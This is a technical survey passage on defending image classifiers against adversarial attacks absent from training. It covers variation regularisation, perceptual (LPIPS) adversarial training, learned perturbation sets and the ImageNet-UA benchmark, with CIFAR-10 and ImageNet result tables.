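A network's loss can be much higher under attacks absent from training. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius $8/255$ had a loss of 0.93 against that noise, 2.44 at twice the radius and 5.13 under StAdv. For comparison, giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of 2.30. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also reports that networks adversarially trained at one attack size perform substantially worse at others.

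### Variation

To bound the attack part, Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$ that works from those numbers. The *variation* of $h$ over a perturbation set $N$ is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

$$\mathcal{V}(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{u, v \in N(x)} \| h(u) - h(v) \|_2.$$

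Suppose that $g$ changes its output by at most $\sigma$ times the change in the features, and that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in the output. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\, \sigma\, \mathcal{V}(h, T).$$

The bound holds because the worst input in $S$ and the worst input in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition. Multiplying that maximum by $\sigma$ and then $\rho$ limits the difference in loss. In most of the experiments, $h$ is the whole network and the features are its logits, so $\sigma = 1$.

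This bound can be far too high, because it doesn't depend on $S$. If the source and target sets are the same, the attack part is zero but the bound usually isn't. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which replaces variation with the distance in feature space from the most remote point of $T$ to its nearest neighbour in $S$. This distance is zero when the sets match. But a defender who doesn't know $T$ can't calculate either quantity.

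### From source variation to target variation

The defender can calculate the variation over $S$. An *expansion function* $s$ converts it into a limit on the variation over $T$. It must be increasing, approach zero as its input does, and satisfy

$$\mathcal{V}(h, T) \le s\big(\mathcal{V}(h, S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor in the class that the defender might use. If such a function exists, lowering the source variation lowers the bound on the attack part. The defender doesn't even need to know $s$, although without it there is no way to tell how much protection a given reduction buys.

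With linear features and an $\ell_2$ ball, the relationship is simple. Suppose that $h$ stretches distances by at most a factor of 3. In a ball of radius 0.5, the two most distant points are 1 apart, so the variation is 3. In a ball of radius 1 they are 2 apart, so it is 6. Doubling the radius always doubles the variation, and $s(z) = 2z$ is an expansion function. (The tighter distance for this pair of balls is only 1.5.)

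No expansion function exists when the source contains only the clean image, because the source variation is then zero for every $h$ while the target variation can be anything. Even with a larger source set, none exists if the class of functions is flexible enough, because a function can then be constant inside the source ball and change sharply just outside it.

Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists when the features are linear and have a bounded condition number, the source is an $\ell_p$ ball, and the target is the union of that ball with any $\ell_q$ ball. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the features stretch any direction. If it is at most $B$, the expansion function from an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ to a larger one of radius $\varepsilon_2$ is $s(z) = B(\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)z$.

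The factor $B$ appears because the proof uses the least stretched direction for the source and the most stretched direction for the target. Using the most stretched direction for both removes $B$, since every norm ball contains a small $\ell_2$ ball that extends in that direction. For an $\ell_2$ source and a target that adds $\ell_\infty$ noise, the slope is then at most the larger of 1 and $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_\infty/\varepsilon_2$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon_2$ is now the source radius. For CIFAR-10, with $n = 3{,}072$ and the usual radii of $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$, this bound is about 3.5.

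An experiment with artificial data showed the dependence on dimension. Dai and colleagues drew random linear feature extractors and compared their variation under $\ell_2$ noise of radius 0.01 and $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius 0.05. The formula allows a slope of up to 25 in 25 dimensions and 50 in 100 dimensions. The measured slopes were about 21 and 39.

There is no such theorem for neural networks. Dai and colleagues instead measured the source and target variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each type of training noise. When they plotted target variation against source variation for pairs of $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ sets, a line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. They suggest this is because networks are piecewise linear. When the source was StAdv, a straight line fitted poorly because target variation rose steeply at first and then more slowly. The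 plots cover only the networks they trained, so they don't establish a limit for every network that training could produce.

### Training with a variation penalty

If an expansion function exists, it makes sense to penalise source variation during training. *Variation regularisation* adds it to the adversarial training loss:

$$\min_{f = g \circ h} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{u, v \in S(x_i)} \| h(u) - h(v) \|_2 \Big].$$

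The first term is still necessary because a network that gives every image the same output has zero variation and no gap between attacks, but is useless. To estimate the second term, the method starts from two randomly altered copies of an image and uses PGD to push their features apart while keeping both copies in the source set. This search does not use the label, and it slows training.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The source noise has radius 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and $8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$. The attacker can use any of the attacks in the "All" column, but only the source noise and one other attack in each of the last four columns.

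| Source, penalty | Clean | Source | All | $\ell_\infty$, $12/255$ | $\ell_2$, 1 | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, none | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 66.52% |
| $\ell_2$, $\lambda = 1$ | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 67.30% |
| $\ell_\infty$, none | 82.83% | 47.47% | 2.48% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 47.47% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 48.84% |

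The largest gain was against StAdv, although the network never trained on it. With $\ell_2$ noise as the starting point, this gain came with a drop of about three points in clean accuracy. With $\ell_\infty$ noise as the starting point, union accuracy rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, but clean accuracy fell by almost ten points. A weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.3$ gave 8.28% union accuracy and 79.36% clean accuracy, which kept more than half the gain in union accuracy with about a third of the drop in clean accuracy.

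The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance or gradient masking. Over three training runs with $\ell_\infty$ noise, union accuracy averaged 13.35% with the penalty and 2.16% without it, and the standard deviations were below one percentage point. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, broke no further images after the other parts of AutoAttack had run.

Gains varied between datasets. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a light penalty raised union accuracy from 25.68% to 31.82% for an $\ell_\infty$ source and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy rose from 2.42% to 3.48% and clean accuracy fell by six points. Dai and colleagues also combined the penalty with training on LPIPS attacks.

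Knowing the attacks in advance usually helps much more than adding a penalty. A ResNet-18 trained with the MAX rule on all four target attacks had 27.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.27% and 10.58% for the two penalised networks. On a wider network, MAX did worse than the penalty, with 4.98% against 13.26%, but Dai and colleagues suspect that MAX needed more than 100 epochs of training.

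A defender also has to choose $\lambda$ without seeing the target attacks, and accuracy on the source noise gives little guidance. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.05 to 0.5 in the $\ell_\infty$ experiments, source accuracy stayed between 48% and 49.3%, while union accuracy increased from 2.29% to 12.59%. The defender would have to decide how much clean accuracy to give up without knowing how much robustness to unseen attacks it would gain.

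### How well does the bound predict the loss?

Dai and colleagues used the slopes measured on real networks to predict the loss under each target attack. The next table compares these predictions with the measured losses for CIFAR-10 networks.

| Source | Target | No penalty: predicted, measured | With penalty: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, $8/255$ | $\ell_\infty$, $16/255$ | 12.85, 2.44 | 3.64, 1.76 |
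| $\ell_\infty$, $8/255$ | StAdv | 9.87, 5.13 | 3.05, 2.11 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, $8/255$ | 18.52, 2.65 | 5.38, 1.77 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1 | 1.91, 1.93 | 1.16, 1.51 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | StAdv | 16.51, 12.26 | 4.88, 2.10 |

Most of the predictions are too high to be useful, because they exceed 2.30, the loss from assigning equal probabilities. The penalty made them tighter, because the straight line overestimates most at high variation. In the fourth row, the measured loss is higher than the prediction. A valid upper bound can't be exceeded, so an input to the calculation, such as the slope or PGD's estimate of the variation, must have been too low.

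Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be loose and can poorly predict the loss under unforeseen attacks. They also say that the penalty's success depends on an expansion function existing between $\ell_p$ balls, and that it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks. The theory therefore motivates the penalty, but the evidence for using it comes from the measured accuracies.

### A bound for sets that only overlap

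The 2022 bound assumes that the target contains the source, which excludes an attacker who swaps $\ell_2$ noise for $\ell_\infty$ noise. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues drop this assumption. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be any two perturbation sets that contain the clean image, and let $C_1$ be the one with the higher loss. Write $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ for the furthest that an attacker limited to each set can move the logits from those of the clean image $x$. With high probability over a sample of $n$ images,

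$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \le \frac{M}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i) \big) + D.$$

Here $h$ is the whole network, $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's logits, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof compares each altered image with the clean one. If one attack moves the logits by at most 2 and the other by at most 0.4, the two sets of altered logits are at most 2.4 apart, whether or not the perturbation sets overlap. The theorem also requires a bounded loss. Cross-entropy is unbounded in general, and the error rate is bounded but jumps at the decision boundary, so the theorem fits capped cross-entropy better than either.

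The defender still can't measure the distance for the unknown attack. In the example, halving the known attack's distance from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the total only from 2.4 to 2.2. Training on the known attack helps much only if it also makes the logits less sensitive to the unknown one. The new bound doesn't show that this will happen, so it replaces the containment assumption but not the expansion function.

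It suggests a simpler penalty, the largest distance between the logits of the clean image and those of any permitted altered version. The researchers call this adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation, where $\ell_2$ refers to the distance between logits, not to the noise. Variation is between one and two times this distance, so the two penalties should behave similarly. The simpler one requires searching for only one altered image.

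### Random noise as a penalty

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tried penalties that need no search, which add uniform or Gaussian noise to the image and penalise the resulting change in the logits. They used these penalties in both initial training and later fine-tuning, but the comparison below covers only initial training. Each CIFAR-10 network is a wide ResNet trained on a single type of noise. The last two columns cover 12 attacks, including StAdv, ReColor, distortions such as snow and elastic warping, and the attack used in training.

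| Source | Penalty | Clean | Source | StAdv | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | None | 91.1% | 70.0% | 0.8% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| | Variation | 90.0% | 70.4% | 13.4% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| | Distance from clean | 89.6% | 70.3% | 17.4% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| | Uniform noise | 88.3% | 66.7% | 26.2% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| | Gaussian noise | 86.9% | 68.2% | 16.5% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
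| $\ell_\infty$, $8/255$ | None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| | Variation | 82.6% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| | Distance from clean | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| | Uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 51.6% | 8.4% |
| | Gaussian noise | 80.7% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 52.1% | 6.3% |

All four penalties improved average and union accuracy. Uniform noise gave the highest union accuracy from both sources. The bound doesn't explain this, because a network can be insensitive to random noise and still have a direction in which its logits change sharply. The noise penalties reduced accuracy against the training attack, by more than ten points in one case, whereas the two adversarial penalties preserved it. Accuracy against some other attacks also fell. For example, with the $\ell_\infty$ source, uniform noise lowered accuracy against a "glitch" distortion from 75.9% to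 67.1%.

Union accuracy stayed below 9% in every row, but it was higher against a shorter list of attacks. With a stronger distance penalty ($\lambda = 1$ instead of 0.5), a network trained only on $\ell_2$ noise had 31.3% union accuracy against $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, StAdv and ReColor attacks, up from 1.2% without the penalty. MAX training on all four attacks reached 37.4%. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ radii here were 0.5 and $8/255$, smaller than the target radii in the 2022 tests, which probably explains part of the better result.

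### What access to the attacker buys

In the example with points at $-3$ and $3$, a defender who could consult the attacker would need to ask only one question. The defender proposes a cut-off of 2.5 and asks for an altered input that it misclassifies. If the attacker can move only the left-hand points, no such input exists, and the defender keeps 2.5. If the attacker can move the right-hand points, the attacker provides one, and the defender switches to a cut-off below $-2$.

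Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro study this kind of access in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*. Their *perfect attack oracle* takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns a permitted alteration that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists. The simplest algorithm goes through the training set, updates the classifier after each counterexample, and stops after a full pass without one. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust and there are enough training examples, the final classifier has low robust error on new inputs over the whole perturbation set, even though the learner never needs a description of that set.

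The number of counterexamples depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees examples one at a time and some classifier in the class labels them all correctly. The dimension is 10 for 1,024 possible cut-offs on a line, because the learner can halve the remaining candidates after every mistake, and it is infinite if the cut-off can be anywhere on the line. Montasser and colleagues prove that learning with a perfect oracle and no other knowledge of the perturbation set is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.

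Knowing a family of candidate sets reduces the need for access. Lechner and colleagues show that ordinary training data are enough if the candidates are nested, such as $\ell_2$ balls of unknown radius, and some classifier perfectly resists the real attacker. The learner finds the largest candidate set for which it can still classify every training example robustly, and that set contains the real one. This approach can fail when no classifier is perfectly robust, as in the image experiments, or when the attacker may use either of two nested families, such as $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls. A perfect oracle makes learning possible in both cases. Allowing abstention on altered inputs also solves the second problem, because the learner can train a classifier for each family and answer only when the two agree.

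A perfect oracle would have to solve the inner maximisation exactly, which nobody can do for a large network. With an imperfect attack such as PGD, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee low error only against that same attack algorithm, so a stronger search of the same perturbation set might still succeed. They leave open when robustness to the attack algorithm used in training extends to a different one at test time.

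In their third form of access, the learner sees each altered input and its true label after deployment, and updates the classifier after every successful attack. If some classifier in the class would have resisted every attack, the number of successful attacks is at most the class's Littlestone dimension, even if the attacker keeps changing methods. This limit can be very large for neural networks. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights belongs to a class of at most $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ classifiers, and the general bound for a class of that size is 320 million successful attacks.

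## Can one broad perturbation set stand in for attacks nobody has named?

Variation regularisation starts from one narrow perturbation set and tries to extend robustness beyond it. A defender can instead start from a much larger set, containing every change to an image that people can't see. If two images look the same to people, a classifier should give both the same label, however the attacker made the second one. Training on this set would cover faint noise, slight warping and small colour shifts together, along with invisible attacks that nobody has invented yet.

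*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a training method. Its ideal perturbation set contains every image whose difference from the original is too small for a person to notice. Nobody can compute that set, and people can't judge each image during training, so the method uses a neural network to measure the difference.

### How LPIPS measures distance

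LPIPS compares the activations inside a network when it processes each of the two images. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of activations at every position. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale the list at each position to length 1.
2. Divide the values in each layer by $\sqrt{wh}$, where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of its grid, so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
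3. Join the values from all the chosen layers into one long list $\phi(x)$. The distance is $d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$.

Suppose one layer has a 2 × 2 grid, and the activations at one position change from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$. After rescaling, the change is from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has length 0.28. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives an LPIPS distance of 0.14. If the activations had doubled to $(6, 8)$ instead, the distance would be zero.

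To check the measure against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers two images for one second each, with a short blank between them, and asked whether they were the same. The workers made about 14,000 judgements, covering seven attacks at three sizes each. When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the average distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

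That is good evidence about averages, but a fixed LPIPS radius doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible. At a radius of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by one perceptual attack and 27% of those made by another. At a radius of 1, they noticed 25% and 45%. (They called 4% of identical pairs different.)

### Searching the perceptual set

PGD needs a steepest step and a projection, and both are hard to compute when a network defines the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks that approximate them.

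Perceptual PGD (PPGD) looks for the step that raises the loss most for a given change in $\phi$. If the matrix $J$ describes how $\phi$ responds to each pixel, the best direction is $(J^\top J)^{-1} \nabla L$. Suppose two pixels affect the loss equally, but the first moves $\phi$ twice as far as the second, in a perpendicular direction. The best step then changes the second pixel four times as much as the first. Inverting $J^\top J$ would take too long for a real network, so PPGD approximates the best direction with a few rounds of a standard iterative method. After each step, it moves the image back inside the radius.

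The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty during the search:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the radius and grows with distance outside it. LPA starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplies it by ten if the result lies outside the radius, trying five values in all. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back.

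Fast-LPA reduces the computation needed for training by making a single run of ten steps, during which $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 10, and by skipping the projection. Its images can therefore end up outside the radius, which makes it unsuitable for testing but does no harm in training. Perceptual adversarial training uses Fast-LPA in the inner problem of the usual min-max objective and attacks only images that the network already classifies correctly. The LPIPS distance can come from a separate AlexNet or from the classifier itself as it trains.

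### Results on attacks not used in training

The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The noise radii are $8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ and 1 for $\ell_2$, and the union covers the four attacks in the middle columns. LPA has a radius of 0.5, measured with AlexNet.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
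| $\ell_2$ noise | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four, MAX rule | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training matched or beat the MAX rule on union accuracy in about a quarter of the time, without using any of the four attacks. On ImageNet-100, the better perceptual network had 32.5% union accuracy against these four attacks and JPEG, compared with 12.3% for training on $\ell_2$ noise. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.6% versus 75.3%.

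One perceptual radius can cover such different attacks because their LPIPS distances are similar. Their $\ell_p$ distances vary so widely that a norm ball would have to be huge to contain them all.

The AlexNet version beat a network trained on StAdv, which had 53.9% accuracy against StAdv. But doubling the size of the StAdv perturbations in training raised that figure to 76.1%, so some of the benefit of perceptual training may come from training on larger perturbations than the test uses.

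### Are these attacks really unforeseen?

Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS set contains a large part of the attacks used to test it. The set includes many slightly warped images, so training on it prepares a model for warping attacks such as StAdv, even if nobody has named them.

The coverage is incomplete, however. On CIFAR-10, images from the four test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, against a training radius of 1. With a perceptually trained ResNet-50, the average was 0.88, against a radius of 0.5. The attackers therefore had many perturbations outside the nominal set used in training. The attacks are unforeseen under the definition in *Position Paper*, but not under the stricter one that Dai and colleagues gave in 2022, which requires the attacker's set to contain the defender's.

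Robustness fell quickly when the set of perturbations used in training shrank. Lowering the AlexNet radius from 1 to 0.7 reduced union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7%. Adding a projection to Fast-LPA, so that training images stayed within the radius, cut the other version's union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. The method seems to work mainly by covering most of the attacks the model will face, and much less by extending robustness to distant perturbations.

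A small amount of information about the test attacks also leaks into training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain their choice of radii by the distances they measured on those attacks. In the game with knowledge sets, using an attack to choose a training setting counts as knowing about it.

### Adding variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues combined perceptual training with their penalty on variation. Here, the penalty limits how far the logits can move within the LPIPS set. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks trained with AlexNet distances and tested at the same attack sizes as before.

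| Radius, penalty | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, none | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 86.9% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 9.4% | 64.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 85.1% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1, none | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
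| 1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

At radius 0.5, the stronger penalty raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and LPA accuracy from 2.2% to 29.7%. It lowered accuracy against each type of noise by about seven points, but clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. This is the best answer so far to the complaint that perceptual training ruins clean accuracy. The regularised network comes within three points of the union accuracy of unregularised training at radius 1, and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher.

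Nearly all of the gain appears between $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Such an abrupt jump would be more convincing if it appeared in several training runs. But a defender could have noticed it without access to StAdv, because accuracy against LPA, an attack in the training set, jumped at the same point.

### Attacking the distance

The LPIPS distance comes from a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. If an invisible change gets a large distance, training leaves it out. Training may also force one label on images from different classes if an obvious change gets a small distance.

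Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, demonstrated the first kind of error. They added $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius 0.05 (about $13/255$), chosen to maximize the LPIPS distance. The noise was almost imperceptible, but nearly every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set was then at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original.

They responded with R-LPIPS, a version of the LPIPS distance trained adversarially. LPIPS can use people's judgments of which of two distorted images looks closer to a reference to learn how much weight to give each activation. R-LPIPS learns these weights while an attacker adds noise to one of the distorted images. On one class of distortions, $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius $8/255$ lowered the score for agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS, and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

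They then attacked the two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks with a version of LPA that uses R-LPIPS to limit the changes. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 0.0% for one network and from 9.8% to 0.2% for the other. This version and the original LPA both had a radius of 0.5, but R-LPIPS gives smaller distances to the same noise, so the same radius may permit larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes as invisible and show examples, but a fair comparison of the attacks would need a study like the one for LPIPS. They left training classifiers with R-LPIPS to future work.

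DreamSim, a newer distance that combines several large vision models and learns from human judgements, matches those judgements better than LPIPS does but isn't robust either, according to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). That paper builds more robust distances from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It also describes LipSim, which imitates DreamSim with a network whose output can't change more than its input does, measured in $\ell_2$ distance. This prevents tiny noise from producing a large perceptual distance, but an obvious change could still produce a small one.

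### A separate budget for each image

It isn't clear that the perceptual distance is what makes perceptual training work. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, suspected that the penalty in Fast-LPA mattered more. They replaced LPIPS with the plain $\ell_2$ length of the noise and removed the radius:

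$$\max_\delta \; L(x + \delta, y) - \lambda \|\delta\|_2.$$

The attacker adds noise only while each extra unit of length raises the loss by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, if the loss on an image rises at a rate of 2 at first and the rate falls steadily to zero by length 1, the attacker stops at length 0.5. If the rate on another image never exceeds 0.8, the attacker adds no noise to it. In practice, images that the network confidently classified correctly got large perturbations, and images that it confidently misclassified got almost none.

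They argue theoretically that a fixed $\lambda$ limits how steeply the worst-case loss rises as the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget grows, so the loss should increase only a little under an attack slightly larger than those in training. The argument doesn't cover attacks that are much larger in $\ell_2$ length, and shifting an image by one pixel can be such an attack.

The comparison below uses ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with training sizes adjusted to make clean accuracy similar. The last column averages results over seven attacks, including StAdv, ReColor, JPEG, elastic distortion and random noise.

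| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, $8/255$ | $\ell_2$, 1 | StAdv | LPA | Average of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ noise | 78.6% | 45.6% | 51.5% | 19.7% | 1.2% | 47.7% |
| MSD | 80.6% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 14.9% | 1.7% | 46.9% |
| Perceptual | 80.3% | 43.2% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 5.1% | 49.4% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 80.4% | 48.1% | 54.2% | 41.6% | 1.5% | 55.4% |

The simple penalty had the best average, although perceptual training did better against StAdv and LPA. On ImageNet-100, the averages over unseen attacks were 40.5% for the penalty and 37.4% for perceptual training. The penalty also needs only five steps per image and no second network. But the results don't include union accuracy, and the noise tests used 40-step PGD instead of AutoAttack, so the networks may be less robust than these figures suggest.

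A further experiment supports the idea of separate budgets. Azizmalayeri and Rohban reduced the radius in ordinary PGD training for images on which the network had little confidence in the correct label. The average over the seven attacks rose from 40.8% to 44.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training, but only from 47.7% to 48.6% for $\ell_2$ training. Separate budgets therefore explain some of the gain, but probably not all.

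*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also removes the hard radius. It draws altered images from a distribution that favours high loss and small $\ell_2$ distance, then gives less weight to the most damaging ones. With its scaling constant set to 1, two images with losses of 1 and 3 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. This improves the chance of withstanding a random perturbation, which is a different goal from withstanding an attacker who searches for the worst one.

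### Changes that people do notice

A patch on a road sign or snow across a photograph is easy to see but doesn't change the correct label. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately exclude such changes from their perturbation set, and training on invisible changes protects unevenly against visible ones. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban attacked ImageNet-100 networks with fog, accuracy was 16.2% after perceptual training, 17.5% after $\ell_2$ training and 13.0% after $\ell_\infty$ training. Against snow, it was 39.4% after perceptual training, 34.7% after $\ell_2$ training and 45.4% after $\ell_\infty$ training.

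Simply increasing the LPIPS radius until it includes heavy snow would also let in changes that alter the correct label. A defender who has examples of snow can instead learn what it does to images. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator $g$ on pairs of original and altered images. It takes an image and a short list of numbers $z$, and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is

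$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The attacker can search this set with ordinary $\ell_2$ PGD by changing $z$ instead of the pixels.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests for a learned set, using pairs held back from training. The set should contain something close to each real altered image, and random draws from the set should produce such images with reasonable probability. They prove that their type of generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, passes both tests if it trains well enough. Neither test checks that every image in the set keeps its original label.

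They learned one perturbation set from 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on those distortions, on three kinds not used in training, and under attack at the largest radius they tested.

| Training | Clean | Known distortions | New distortions | Attack on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ noise | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |
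| The distorted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Clean accuracy hardly fell, and the gain extended to the new distortions. But the new distortions came from the same three families as the known ones, and nobody chose them to fool the network. The method also needs matched pairs, so someone must already have seen that kind of change. This makes it better suited to changes in weather and lighting than to new kinds of attack.

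*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) measures a change by how far it moves an image $x$ towards training images of other classes. This measure, Projected Displacement, needs neither the perceptual network nor the matched pairs. For each training image $\tilde{x}$ from another class, it divides the distance moved in the direction of $\tilde{x}$ by half the distance from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$. The largest result is the size of the change. If $\tilde{x}$ is 10 units away and the change moves $x$ 3 units towards it, the result is $3/5 = 0.6$. A change that doesn't move $x$ towards any of the other classes has size zero, however far it moves $x$.

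The resulting set is convex, so attacks can project onto it exactly, which they can't do for LPIPS or DreamSim. On ImageNet, both Projected Displacement and DreamSim could separate most common corruptions from changes that turned one photograph into another of a different class, while no $\ell_\infty$ radius could. Severe weather still scored high on both measures, so a limit of this kind would exclude it. The test also used complete swaps between photographs, which are easier to recognise than a small edit that changes the label. Projected Displacement compares each image with at most 50 examples from each other class, so it could miss an edit that doesn't resemble any of them.

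*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) helps train a classifier with the internal features of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. The attacker in that training still adds $\ell_\infty$ noise, so the perturbation set is no broader.

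## How robust are current defences to attacks they were not trained on?

Researchers mostly tested their own broader defences on short lists of attacks they picked themselves. A defence can do well on one list and badly on another, so a fair comparison needs a shared set of attacks. The ImageNet-UA benchmark provides one for ImageNet photographs, and MultiRobustBench provides one for CIFAR-10.

### The attacks in ImageNet-UA

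Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built the first version from six attacks: $\ell_1$ noise, elastic distortion, JPEG, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Very weak or very strong attacks don't show which networks are more robust, so they calibrated the strength of each attack on networks trained against it. The lowest strength was the largest at which such a network was about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. The highest was the smallest that either pushed its accuracy below 25% or produced images that confuse people. Between these limits, they picked six strengths at which accuracy declined roughly as it does under $\ell_\infty$ noise.

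Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023, in a paper with the same title. The new version has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each is a function $A$ that takes an image $x$ and a list of numbers $\delta$, and returns an altered image. The perturbation set is

$$S(x) = \{\, A(x, \delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $p$ is 2 or $\infty$. The attacker runs PGD on $\delta$ instead of on the pixels. Eight core attacks make up the test:

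- JPEG and elastic distortion work as in the earlier version.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts the brightness of each one.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with striped noise.
- Wood overlays concentric rings, like the grain in a plank.
- Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and borders.
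- Pixel divides the image into blocks and pixelates each block to a different degree.

Defenders may not use these eight for training or tuning, but they may tune on the other eleven.

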